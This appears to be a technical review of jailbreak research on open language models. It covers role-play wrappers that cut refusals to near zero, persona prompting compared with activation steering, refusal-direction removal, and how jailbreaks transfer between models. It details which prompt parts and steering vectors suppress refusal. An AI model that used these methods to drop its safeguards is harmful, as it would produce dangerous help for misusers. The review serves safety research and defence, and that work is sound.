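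| Model and benchmark | Refusals: plain → wrapped | Harmful compliance: plain → wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, AdvBench | 87.9% → 5.9% | 4.5% → 90.1% |
| Llama, HarmBench | 54.2% → 10.4% | 27.8% → 69.4% |
| Gemma, AdvBench | 52.7% → 4.2% | 0.5% → 85.9% |
| Gemma, HarmBench | 41.0% → 5.9% | 14.5% → 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5, AdvBench | 96.5% → 5.7% | 1.1% → 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5, HarmBench | 49.5% → 4.8% | 35.4% → 75.8% |
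| Qwen3, AdvBench | 99.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 97.3% |
| Qwen3, HarmBench | 69.8% → 0.0% | 25.0% → 86.0% |

In the first experiment, plain requests came with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and wrapped requests came with none, so the wrapper and the missing system prompt could each have contributed to the drop in refusals. Only Gemma received no system prompt in either condition, and its refusals still fell steeply. The second experiment kept the system prompt the same throughout, and the complete wrappers cut refusals from 78.0% to 4.4% on average in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The missing system prompt therefore can't explain most of the effect.

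Gemma's starting rates in the table are probably too low. Gemma refused 52.7% of plain AdvBench requests in the first experiment, which scored its responses with keyword rules, and 98.8% in the second, which used a language model as the judge. The keyword rules could count a long response as a non-refusal if it contained enough procedural wording, even when it also contained refusal phrases. The low end of the 41.0% to 99.4% range is therefore probably due in large part to the measurement method.

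These wrappers did much more than remove refusals, unlike the personas that Zhang and colleagues first tested on GPT-4o-mini. Both results could be right if the scenario and the instructions supply most of the harmful content.

### Persona, scenario and instructions

The second experiment split each wrapper into three parts. The persona is the role and assignment that come before the request. The scenario is the framing around the request. The response instructions follow the request and set out the task, the rules and the form of the answer. Each part could be present or absent, which gave eight combinations, including the plain request with none of them. Removing a part did not change the request or the wording of the other parts.

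The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both benchmarks and all four wrappers. Responses that neither refused nor gave harmful help make up the rest of each row.

| Parts around the request | Refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
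| Persona and instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

No single part of the prompt had much effect by itself, and the persona had the least. With Qwen3 included in the analysis, adding instructions to a scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 points (95% interval 51.9 to 55.4). Adding a scenario to instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding a persona to both raised it by 12.4.

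The persona alone is therefore not the main cause in these wrappers. But 12.4 points is an underestimate of its contribution, because the other two parts had already produced most of the possible increase. In the three-model figures, a persona added 31.2 points to a scenario alone and 24.5 to instructions alone. One way to divide the credit is to average each part's effect over the six possible orders of adding the parts. This gives the persona about 15 of the 66 points, the scenario 24 and the instructions 27.

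The result also depends on the kind of persona. Chowdhury and colleagues used professional roles, and models given only the role still refused 73.3% of requests. Personas selected to prevent refusals, like those of Zhang and colleagues, can lower the refusal rate much more.

In the table, combining a persona with a scenario gave a refusal rate of 23.6% and a harmful compliance rate of 50.5%. Combining a scenario with instructions gave almost the same refusal rate, 23.7%, but a harmful compliance rate of 65.8%. The instructions seem to affect what the model writes as well as whether it refuses.

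The labels are a bigger source of uncertainty than the sample size. The judges marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses as uncertain, including 8,001 they had labelled as harmful compliance. If every uncertain or ambiguous label were wrong in the least favourable way, adding instructions to a scenario would still raise harmful compliance by at least 17.9 points, and adding a scenario to instructions would raise it by at least 9.9. Label errors could change the persona's 12.4-point increase to anything from a 26.5-point decrease to a 46.3-point increase. Such one-sided errors are unlikely, but no representative human audit measured the actual error.

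In later tests using only the scenario and instructions from two of the wrappers, the judge found harmful content in 74% to 96% of responses to harmful requests, depending on the model, and in 32% to 43% of responses to their harmless counterparts. The wrappers may have made the models more likely to write about attacks whatever the user asked for, or the judge may have reacted to the subject matter. Either way, some responses counted as harmful compliance may not have helped with the specific request.

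### From the request to the start of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues then measured how a wrapper changes the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. They averaged activations over the request tokens and, separately, over the template tokens that open the assistant's turn. For each set of tokens, they subtracted the average for the harmless counterparts from the average for the harmful requests and called the difference the harmful-benign contrast.

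Let *r* be the contrast for plain requests and *δ* the contrast for the same requests inside a wrapper. The projection score measures how much of the original contrast remains:

ρ = (δ·r) / (r·r)

A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means nothing remains along it. Suppose *r* is (3, 4) both over the request and at the start of the answer. If the wrapped contrast is (4, 2) over the request, the score there is (12 + 8) / 25, or 0.80. If it is (1, 0) at the start of the answer, the score there is 3 / 25, or 0.12. The paper calls the score "harmfulness retention" at the request and "refusal transfer" at the start of the answer.

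The team compared requests that a wrapper had turned from refusal to non-refusal with requests that the model still refused. These are the scores for the last quarter of the layers in Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

| Benchmark and outcome | Score at the request | Score where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal reversed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, still refused | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
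| HarmBench, refusal reversed | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, still refused | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

Scores at the request were about the same whether or not the model went on to refuse, but scores at the start of the answer were consistently lower when it no longer refused. Most of the drop came from the contrast shrinking, to between 17% and 29% of its original size on AdvBench, though its direction also changed. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation", after the idea that a link normally carries information about harm from the request to the refusal.

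These transformers process tokens from left to right, so the part of the wrapper that comes after the request can't alter the activations over the request, which partly explains the high scores there. The low scores at the start of the answer may partly reflect the change in behaviour itself. Without a wrapper, the model is about to refuse the harmful request and answer the harmless one. With a wrapper, it is about to answer both, so its activations for the two requests would probably become more alike whatever caused the change.

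The models also still refused some AdvBench requests after a large loss of contrast, when the average score was only 0.26 to 0.30. The groups of remaining refusals were often very small, with four requests for one combination of model and wrapper and none for others. The gap persisted when the team excluded groups of fewer than 10 or 20 refusals and used one common reference for both outcomes, but this left only the historical wrapper for Gemma. Qwen3 refused nothing inside the wrappers, so no comparison is possible for that model.

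The same pattern appeared with automatically generated role-play prompts and in Llama-3.1-70B, though the larger model was harder to attack. The security-exercise wrapper raised the 70B model's harmful compliance on AdvBench from 2.5% to 34.2%. With that wrapper, the 70B model still refused 64.8% of requests, compared with 8.5% for the 8B version. Letting Qwen3 reason before it answered did little to reduce harmful compliance, which was 91.1% on AdvBench and 87.9% on HarmBench.

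Chua and colleagues continued to track the activations as the model wrote its answer. In successful DAN and PAIR attacks, both the harmfulness and the refusal signals became strong again. They conclude that the model recognises the harm too late to refuse. The evidence for recognition is limited because they defined the harmfulness direction for this stage by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so a strong signal may only reflect the kind of text the model is producing. They also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked.

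### Restoring refusal, and the cost

To test whether the activations at the start of the answer affect refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues changed them while leaving the prompt alone. Their edit, called repair, added back the contrast that the wrapper had removed. With the best setting for each wrapper, this restored refusal on AdvBench to 100% in Llama, 92.3–100% in Gemma and 71.1–100% in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, it raised refusal by 99.2 percentage points for the security-exercise wrapper but by only 0.2 points for the military one.

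The opposite edit weakened the contrast in plain harmful requests, and up to 96.8% of them no longer drew a refusal. The strongest results came from reversing the contrast rather than only removing it. The team built both edits from the same requests it tested them on and reported the best of many settings, so the percentages are probably optimistic. The results still show that activations at this point can control refusal.

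A further experiment cancelled the effect of one part of the wrapper at a time. It shifted the activations at the start of the answer towards their average for prompts without that part, then tested the edit on 258 AdvBench requests not used to build it. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over two wrappers. The scenario and instruction edits used prompts without a persona.

| Model | Harmful compliance: scenario edit | Harmful compliance: instruction edit | Harmful compliance: persona edit | Refusals of harmless requests: scenario edit |
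|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −54.5 | −29.4 | −3.7 | +33.5 |
| Gemma | −71.7 | −33.1 | −16.1 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | −36.5 | −10.9 | +0.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3 | −13.2 | −35.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

The persona edit again had the smallest effect, but a persona in the prompt could make the other edits less effective. When the persona was present, the scenario edit reduced Llama's harmful compliance by only 14.1 points and no longer reduced Qwen3's. The persona may cause the model to comply in another way, so that cancelling the scenario is no longer enough.

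The scenario edit is a poor safeguard for Llama and Gemma because it makes them refuse too many harmless requests. Gemma's refusal rate on these requests rose by nearly 90 percentage points. But even before the edit, 81.8% of its responses to them under the military wrapper were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9.3% were useful. After the edit, Gemma refused almost everything, but about 44% of its responses were useful because the refusals often included safe advice.

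In Llama, three attention heads, which carry information between tokens, account for some of the effect. Replacing their outputs with those for the same request without the scenario reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 points and raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4. That increase is small partly because of the method, since the replacement outputs for a harmless request come from a prompt that the model would normally answer anyway. Inserting the scenario's outputs into a prompt that lacked it raised harmful compliance by only 20.5 points, so the heads don't control compliance on their own.

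The team did not clearly establish what the heads respond to. The heads may distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it, but the effect also changed when the wording changed and the meaning didn't. Tests of which later parts of the model the heads act through were also inconclusive. At least 230 of the 258 requests had already appeared in the team's earlier analyses of Llama.

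## Do prompted personas and activation steering expose the same weakness?

Prompted personas and activation steering expose the same weakness only in part. Both can make a model stop refusing, but the most harmful personas often differ between the two methods. When a system prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to be conscientious and agreeable, it gave unsafe responses to about 4% of harmful requests. When researchers steered its activations towards the same two traits, the figure was 82%. However, the strengths of a prompt and a steering vector can't be measured on the same scale, so the larger effect may only mean that the steering was stronger.

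### Steering the model's picture of the user

In an early study, *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their personas described the user instead of the model. To prompt a persona, they preceded the request with about 100 first-person statements of the kind that, for example, a selfish user might make. To steer toward one, they added a vector for the trait to the residual stream, or subtracted it to suggest the opposite trait.

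The 100 test requests came from AdvBench, but another language model had reworded them to sound less harmful because Llama 2 refused all the originals. A judge model checked whether each response began to answer or showed willingness to, so the score measures willingness rather than harmful compliance. The score was 39% without a persona.

| Persona of the user | Described in the prompt | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
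|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Altruistic | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Law-abiding | 35% | 38% | 34% |
| Close-minded | 28% | 31% | 48% |
| Selfish | 27% | 23% | 53% |
| Unlawful | 13% | 32% | 48% |
| Prefers coffee to tea | 42% | 45% | 40% |

Steering reached a maximum of 53%, when Ghandeharioun and colleagues subtracted the vector for selfishness. The best prompt reached 46%, only four points above the prompt about coffee. With only 100 requests, small differences could be due to chance. They also chose the layer for steering by its success in these experiments, which gave steering an advantage.

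Subtracting the selfishness vector gave 53% and adding the altruism vector gave 38%, though the two should have similar effects. The team built the vectors from yes-or-no questions, so each vector also contained something of the answer "yes". A vector's label therefore doesn't fully describe what the vector does.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that changing the user persona worked better than targeting refusal directly. Subtracting a refusal vector raised the compliance rate only to 42%. They made that vector from yes-or-no questions about declining to answer, which probably explains the weak result, since ablating the direction that Arditi and colleagues found removes most refusals.

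The team also investigated why the personas worked. They inserted activations from a steered request into a second prompt that asked about the user's motives. When the request had been steered away from selfishness, the model gave more charitable explanations. For example, it said that a user requesting misinformation wanted to present a fictional study and make readers think critically. This resembles the effect of persuasive rewording, which sometimes makes a harmful request look harmless to the model.

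Preliminary tests on Google's Gemma 7B gave mixed results. Adding the vector for a power-seeking user made Llama 2 less willing to answer, but adding the same kind of vector made Gemma more willing. Gemma answered 79% of requests with the vector added and 58% with it subtracted. The coffee vector had almost as large an effect (78% and 58%). These rates are not comparable with Llama's, because a request to Gemma counted as answered if steering succeeded at any one of many layers.

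### Twenty-five personalities and three methods

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Persona Non Grata*, giving the persona to the model itself. They wrote 25 profiles using the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Ten profiles set a single trait high or low, ten combined traits, four represented Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and a mixture of the three, and one was neutral.

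The team applied the profiles through a system prompt of about 50 words, through the same prompt with five harmless sample exchanges written in the persona's manner, and through steering, which added a vector for each trait in the profile to the residual stream. They then sent about 380 harmful requests in eight subject areas, and Llama Guard 3 labelled each response safe or unsafe.

| Model | ASR: neutral prompt | ASR: persona prompt | ASR: persona prompt and examples | ASR: steering |
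|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

The last three columns are averages over the 24 non-neutral profiles. Since the judge checked only for unsafe content, the figures don't measure how useful the responses were. There is also limited evidence that the judge, Llama Guard, is accurate. Three people who labelled 100 responses agreed with one another reasonably well (a kappa of 0.71), but that does not measure their agreement with Llama Guard. Llama Guard matched the majority vote of three automated judges on 90.5% of 1,500 responses, but its own vote counted toward that majority.

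Persona prompts clearly raised the attack success rate of all four models. The harmless examples reversed most of that rise in Llama and all of it in Gemma, but had little effect on the Qwen models. Prompted personas can therefore vary greatly in strength as attacks, even with the same character description.

Li and colleagues conclude that the weak point depends on the architecture, with Llama more vulnerable to steering and Gemma and Qwen more vulnerable to prompting. The steering results don't support this for Gemma. Its ASR under steering was 10.8%, almost the same as the 10.7% with a neutral prompt, and it stayed between 9.5% and 11.7% for every profile. Gemma may resist steering, or the vectors may have been too weak to have any effect.

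Li and colleagues used the same steering strength for all four models in this comparison. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the length of the residual-stream vector varies a lot between model families and between layers, so a fixed strength can be negligible in one model or layer and overwhelming in another. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), the length also grows with model size. Both papers therefore set the strength as a fraction of that length. Llama was the only model in which Li and colleagues checked that steering produced the intended personality, so Gemma's low ASR is not evidence of robustness.

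### The conscientious, agreeable persona

The profile that combined high conscientiousness with high agreeableness describes an organized, thorough, sympathetic and kind character. As a system prompt on Llama, it had an ASR of 3.7%, about the same as the neutral prompt. Under steering, its ASR was 81.8%, the highest of any profile on that model and above the 66.2% for the mixture of dark traits. The ASR rose in all eight subject areas, including from 4% to 100% for requests about violence.

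Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the refusal direction. They measured the cosine similarity between each trait vector and that direction. A negative value means that adding the trait moves activations away from refusal. The next table gives the similarity averaged over the layers they measured in Llama, along with the ASR for the ten single-trait profiles.

| Trait | Cosine with refusal | Prompted ASR: high / low | Steered ASR: high / low |
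|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.09 | 10.5% / 10.8% | 81.0% / 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.16 | 5.4% / 41.4% | 77.2% / 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.03 | 5.6% / 20.9% | 48.0% / 62.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.11 | 2.7% / 11.3% | 72.3% / 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.08 | 31.3% / 5.9% | 8.7% / 62.5% |

The sign of the cosine correctly predicts which end of each trait is riskier under steering, except for extraversion, whose cosine is close to zero. Prompting and steering also give different results for conscientiousness and neuroticism. A careless character is risky when prompted, but its vector points slightly towards refusal. An anxious character had an ASR of 31.3% when prompted and only 8.7% when steered.

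The same table shows that the refusal direction can't be the whole explanation. Steering towards low conscientiousness should strengthen refusal, but the ASR was 29.5%, far above the neutral 3.3%. Steering towards low openness or low agreeableness raised it to more than 40%. Since a vector and its opposite both weakened refusal, part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the activations in any direction. Adding random vectors of the same length would show how large that part is. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* treats such a control as necessary for a causal claim, but Li and colleagues report none.

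The researchers tested whether steering expressed the personality more strongly than the prompt did. Llama answered 50 everyday questions under each method, and another model rated how strongly the responses showed the intended traits. They then looked for the steering strength that best matched the system prompts across three profiles. The best match was the strength they had already used, so repeating the safety test at that strength gave the same result: 3.8% for the conscientious, agreeable persona when prompted and 81.8% when steered.

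This control makes it unlikely that an exaggerated personality caused the result. But the match was worst for the conscientious, agreeable profile, with a gap of 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 for the other two. The control also matches only how a persona sounds on everyday questions, not how much the vector disturbs the rest of the model.

The evidence for a reversal is stronger for this one profile than for the rankings as a whole. When Li and colleagues varied the steering strength for five profiles, the conscientious, agreeable persona never had a lower ASR than the careless one. Across all 24 profiles, however, the rank correlation between prompted and steered ASR was only −0.37 (p = 0.074), which could be due to chance. In the examples they inspected, the conscientious, agreeable persona's unsafe responses were coherent and on topic. Some responses under the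 dark-trait mixture were incoherent, and Llama Guard often labelled those unsafe too.

### Reasoning models under both methods

Reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that its persona is leading it towards a harmful answer. Li and colleagues therefore tested ten of the profiles on two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. Across both kinds of prompt, the attack success rate was 17.9% for DeepSeek and 15.2% for QwQ.

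These averages include the prompts with harmless examples; with the system prompt alone, they were 21.5% and 23.3%. The published results for the same ten profiles average 21.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and between about 27% and 32% on the other three standard models. The reasoning models did little or no better than a much smaller model without extended reasoning. The comparison is approximate because the reasoning models received fewer requests and used different sampling, and the team did not test them with reasoning switched off.

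The two models differed more clearly under steering. On DeepSeek, the conscientious, agreeable persona had an ASR of 60.0%, compared with 25.6% for the dark-trait mixture and 9.4% for the careless persona. QwQ's overall ASR was 9.3% and varied little between personas. Li and colleagues steered these two models at four times the strength they used for the standard models. In a smaller test on DeepSeek at the standard models' strength, the conscientious, agreeable persona still had a higher ASR (51.2%) than the careless one (33.8%).

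DeepSeek's baseline in the steering experiment is puzzling. The neutral profile had an ASR of 28.8%, higher than the 21.7% average for the other nine profiles. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater steering strength, but under their formula a neutral profile has no high or low traits, so there is no vector to strengthen. Something else must have raised the baseline, which makes the individual steered results harder to interpret.

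References to rules and changes of course were more common in QwQ's written reasoning than in DeepSeek's, and longer reasoning was not associated with a lower ASR. Li and colleagues suggest that returning to safety policy may matter more than the length of the reasoning. However, they counted these references and changes by matching word patterns, and they describe the result as exploratory.

### A steered "compliant" persona

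While Li and colleagues compared many personalities, Zhong and Li (2026) studied a single compliant persona in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* to find where in the model it suppresses refusal. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT.

The name "compliant persona" can be misleading because the vector directly contrasts answering with refusing, whereas a personality trait such as agreeableness only implies an attitude toward either. Zhong and Li made the vector by comparing activations under instructions to give full, direct answers with activations under instructions to withhold information, lecture the user or refuse.

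Adding it at layer 20 reduced Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%. With it added, 42.2% of responses counted as "bypass", meaning that they did not refuse and at least one of two judges considered them harmful. The remaining 56.2% counted as "degenerate". In Qwen, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, while bypass rose from 5.1% to 30.0% and degenerate responses from 25.9% to 38.0%.

"Degenerate" is a leftover category for responses that are neither refusals nor harmful. Zhong and Li say that these are typically incoherent or off topic, but a quarter of Qwen's responses were in this category before steering. Both steered models gave coherent answers to all 50 questions in a harmless test set. Some of the 56.2% may therefore be coherent answers that avoided the harmful part of the request, or refusals whose wording was not on the keyword list.

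### Does the persona act after refusal is computed?

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal, but the persona prevents late layers from expressing it. They support this by removing the persona direction at different layers, and by adding the refusal direction before or after the persona. The table shows the results for Llama. StrongREJECT scores run from 0 to 100 here. Another model assigned the leakage scores, which run from 0 (no harmful information) to 3 (several concrete details).

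| Change to Llama | Refusals | Bypass | Llama Guard: unsafe | StrongREJECT | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 41.9% | 7.0 | 0.61 |
| … and removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 46.3% | 6.8 | 0.64 |
| … and removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7 | 0.07 |
| … and removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 6.0 | 0.29 |
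| … and removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 9.9 | 0.54 |
| … with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 44.1% | 7.3 | 0.59 |
| … with refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 98.1% | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| … with refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 36.1% | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| … with refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 53.7% | 2.3 | 0.22 |

The best restoration, 96.8% at layer 20, is also the least informative. Let *h* be the activation, *v* a vector of length 1 along the persona direction, and *a* the amount added. Removing everything along *v* from the sum gives

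(h + av) − ((h + av)·v)v = h − (h·v)v

Adding and then removing the persona at the same layer cancels the amount *a* and leaves the original activation without its own component along *v*, so the model behaves almost as if it had not been steered. The failure at layer 18 is also predictable, because the vector is only added two layers later.

The results at layers 22 and 24 are better evidence. Removing the added vector's direction at layer 22, after two further layers had processed the vector, still restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing it at layer 24 restored them to 49.8%. Much of the vector's effect on refusal must therefore depend on computations after layer 22, and part of it has moved into other directions by layer 24. Qwen showed a similar pattern, with refusals at 75.7% after removal at layer 22 and 38.3% at layer 24.

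Removing a random direction at layer 22 did not restore refusal. This is some evidence that the persona direction matters, but the test is easy to pass. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a random direction usually captures very little of it, and removing that direction changes almost nothing. A stricter test would have removed a direction that captures as much of the stream as the persona direction does.

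These results don't show that personas in general act in late layers. Zhong and Li added the persona vector only at layer 20 or later, so it couldn't affect earlier layers. Li and colleagues steered the same Llama model in the second quarter of its layers and obtained an average ASR of 61.8%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found steering most effective about a third of the way through Llama 2 13B. Vectors added earlier may still suppress refusal by influencing late layers, but these experiments don't establish that.

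Zhong and Li also argue that the persona does not simply cancel the refusal direction, because the two are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But the effect of a vector depends on its length as well as its angle:

change in the refusal component = length × cosine

Adding a persona vector of length 10 that has a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction lowers the refusal component by 1.8. Whether that is enough to prevent a refusal depends on how far apart harmful and harmless requests normally are along that direction, so cancellation could account for part of the effect. The persona vector may also contain a different refusal direction, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions can control refusal. This is plausible because one side of the contrast used to build the vector had instructions to refuse.

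### Where the judges contradict each other

The argument that refusal is computed first also relies on comparing the effects of adding the refusal direction at different layers. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona, left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised them to 42.8%. Zhong and Li infer that the persona blocks a refusal signal from earlier layers.

In the early-addition test, however, Llama Guard labelled 98.1% of Llama's responses unsafe, while a StrongREJECT score of 0.8 and a leakage score of 0.01 indicated almost no harmful content. Qwen's results conflict in the same way, with 78.3% of responses labelled unsafe and a leakage score of 0.01. Llama's 95.8% "bypass" rate therefore depends almost entirely on Llama Guard.

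The model may have produced broken text that Llama Guard labelled unsafe because of the request beside it. If so, early addition failed because the two edits together damaged the output, not because a persona blocked refusal. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may introduce a separate failure, but they did not include early addition in their coherence check on harmless questions.

The late additions also worked less well than their refusal rates suggest. Adding refusal at layer 22 raised Llama's refusals by 41 points, but the leakage score also rose, from 0.61 to 0.65. With additions at layers 22 and 24, Llama Guard labeled 53.7% of responses unsafe, but only 24.6% were bypasses, so at least 29% must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. The refusal detector searched the first 500 characters for set phrases, so an apology followed by harmful text would count as a refusal.

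The persona reduced refusals much more than it increased harmful help, whichever judge is right. The average leakage score of 0.61 is below the level for generic background information, though some individual responses were worse. In Qwen, the persona raised the StrongREJECT score from 4.4 to 20.7. When a random direction was also removed, the score was 5.4, but refusals and leakage hardly changed, so either the 20.7 or the 5.4 is probably unreliable.

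### What is shared and what is distinct

Both methods affect refusal. The role-play wrappers that Chowdhury and colleagues studied weaken a signal behind it, and in Llama the riskiest trait vectors tend to point away from the refusal direction. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering vectors changed how often jailbreaks succeeded by interfering with refusal. Removing the vectors' refusal component did not fully restore safety, so they must also weaken it in some other way.

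Prompting and steering appear to affect activations differently, but the difference is smaller than the main comparison by Li and colleagues makes it look. They contrast a cosine similarity of 0.83–0.92 between their two kinds of prompt with 0.11–0.20 between prompting and steering. The first range is an average over many layers, while the second comes from the layers where similarity was lowest. On average, similarity between prompting and steering was about 0.5. Steering also moved activations three to five times as far from the baseline, and the team may have used the higher steering strength for this test. Some of the gap could therefore come from steering pushing activations further in a similar direction.

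Prompting and steering differ most clearly in how well a persona's description predicts its effect. Characters described as careless or manipulative tend to be risky when prompted, and kind or orderly ones tend to be safe. In Llama, a steering vector derived from the same words can have the opposite effect, because it also changes activations unrelated to the character. The compliant persona's name also describes its vector poorly. The vector is almost perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's default character from other roles, so it does not simply move the model out of the assistant role.

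This difference matters most to people who steer models for harmless reasons. An attacker who can add vectors to activations can usually also remove the refusal direction, so they have little need for an agreeable persona. But a company that steers its assistant to be more conscientious may unintentionally weaken refusals, and a safety test of the equivalent system prompt would not reveal it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a way to reduce the problem by learning which part of a vector harms safety and removing it, while keeping the intended change in behaviour.

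## Do these attacks carry over from one model to another?

The general methods of attacking refusal carry over well from one model to another, but the details often don't. Removing a refusal direction has lowered refusals in nearly every chat model researchers have tried it on. But a jailbreak prompt that works reliably on one model may fail on another, even if the developer trained both on the same text and safety examples.

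Three claims are easy to confuse:

- A kind of attack, such as role-play or abliteration, works on many models.
- One particular prompt works on many models.
- A result on one checkpoint, which is one saved set of weights, describes the whole family of models it belongs to.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that researchers usually test one checkpoint but treat the result as a property of its training data and safety training.

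### Kinds of attack

There is strong evidence that kinds of attack carry over from one model to another. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in 13 chat models, and 41 of the 42 models that Young edited refused fewer harmful requests afterwards. Those 41 still refused between 0.6% and 74.3% of the test requests. Young also cites a study that applied one direction-based method to 24 open models. The method's success depended on the individual model rather than on size, and the best predictors were the type of safety training and the architecture.

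Prompt attacks vary in the same way. The persona that Zhang and colleagues optimised on GPT-4o-mini removed most refusals in Qwen2.5-14B but few in Llama-3.1-8B. Of the four standard models that Li and colleagues steered towards different personalities, only Llama became much less safe. An attacker can expect a known kind of attack to have some effect on a new model, but can't predict how large that effect will be.

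### Training the same model again

Developers normally release one pretraining run of each model, so outsiders can't tell whether a weakness comes from the data or from chance. Chang and colleagues used DataDecide, a public collection of small models made for comparing 25 data recipes, which are ways of choosing and filtering pretraining text. For each recipe, they took three models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in the pretraining seed, a number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the text.

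The team gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models produced 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public benchmarks, about 9.6 million responses in all. WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals.

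For each pair of models, the team correlated the two models' vulnerability across the prompts. A high correlation means the same prompts tend to work on both models. The table also shows how often a prompt that got past one model in at least 90% of tries did so on the other. The last column shows how often two jailbreak templates whose success rates differed by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model ranked in the opposite order on the second.

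| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable prompts that stayed reliable | Template leads that reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Averaged over all 25 recipes, repeating the pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by another 0.032. In every recipe, models from the same pretraining run agreed more closely than models from different runs. Which jailbreaks work on a small model therefore depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the pretraining text.

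Even a developer who reran a recipe exactly, with the same seed, would get a model with its own set of weak points. Chang and colleagues repeated one full pretraining run twice with its original seed. Models from different runs among these three correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on the same data than to the 0.985 for models from the same run. Runs with the same seed differ because GPU calculations are not exactly repeatable. In a separate test, such runs already had different weights after one training step.

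### How the noise correction works

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a model's vulnerability to a prompt. Two identical models would get slightly different estimates, so their measured correlation would fall below 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues divided each measured correlation by a term based on how reliable the two sets of estimates are:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

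Here *r* is the measured correlation and *ρ_a* and *ρ_b* are the reliabilities of the two models' estimates. To find a model's reliability, the team split its 20 responses to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlated the two sets of estimates. Ten responses are noisier than 20, so they adjusted the result upwards with a standard formula. If *h* is the correlation between the halves, the reliability of the full set is

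ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

If *h* is 0.90 for both models, the reliability is 1.80 / 1.90, or about 0.947. A measured correlation of 0.932 then becomes 0.932 / 0.947, or about 0.984.

The gap between repeated pretraining runs existed before the correction. In one set of sixteen models, the correction raised the average correlation within a run from 0.932 to 0.985, and the average between runs that shared neither starting weights nor text order from 0.778 to 0.823, an increase of about 6% in both cases. The corrected figure is an estimate and can slightly exceed 1, as it did when the team compared one model with itself using two sampling methods.

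### Strong prompts and best prompts

An attacker can still learn a lot about which prompts work by testing them on a different model. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on each model and tried them on a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe. They worked about 7% less often there, and about 8% less often on a model trained on different data. The 60.9% in the table looks worse because of its strict cutoff. A prompt that works in 90% of tries on one model and 85% on the other counts as a failure, and even models from the same pretraining run agreed on only 75.0%.

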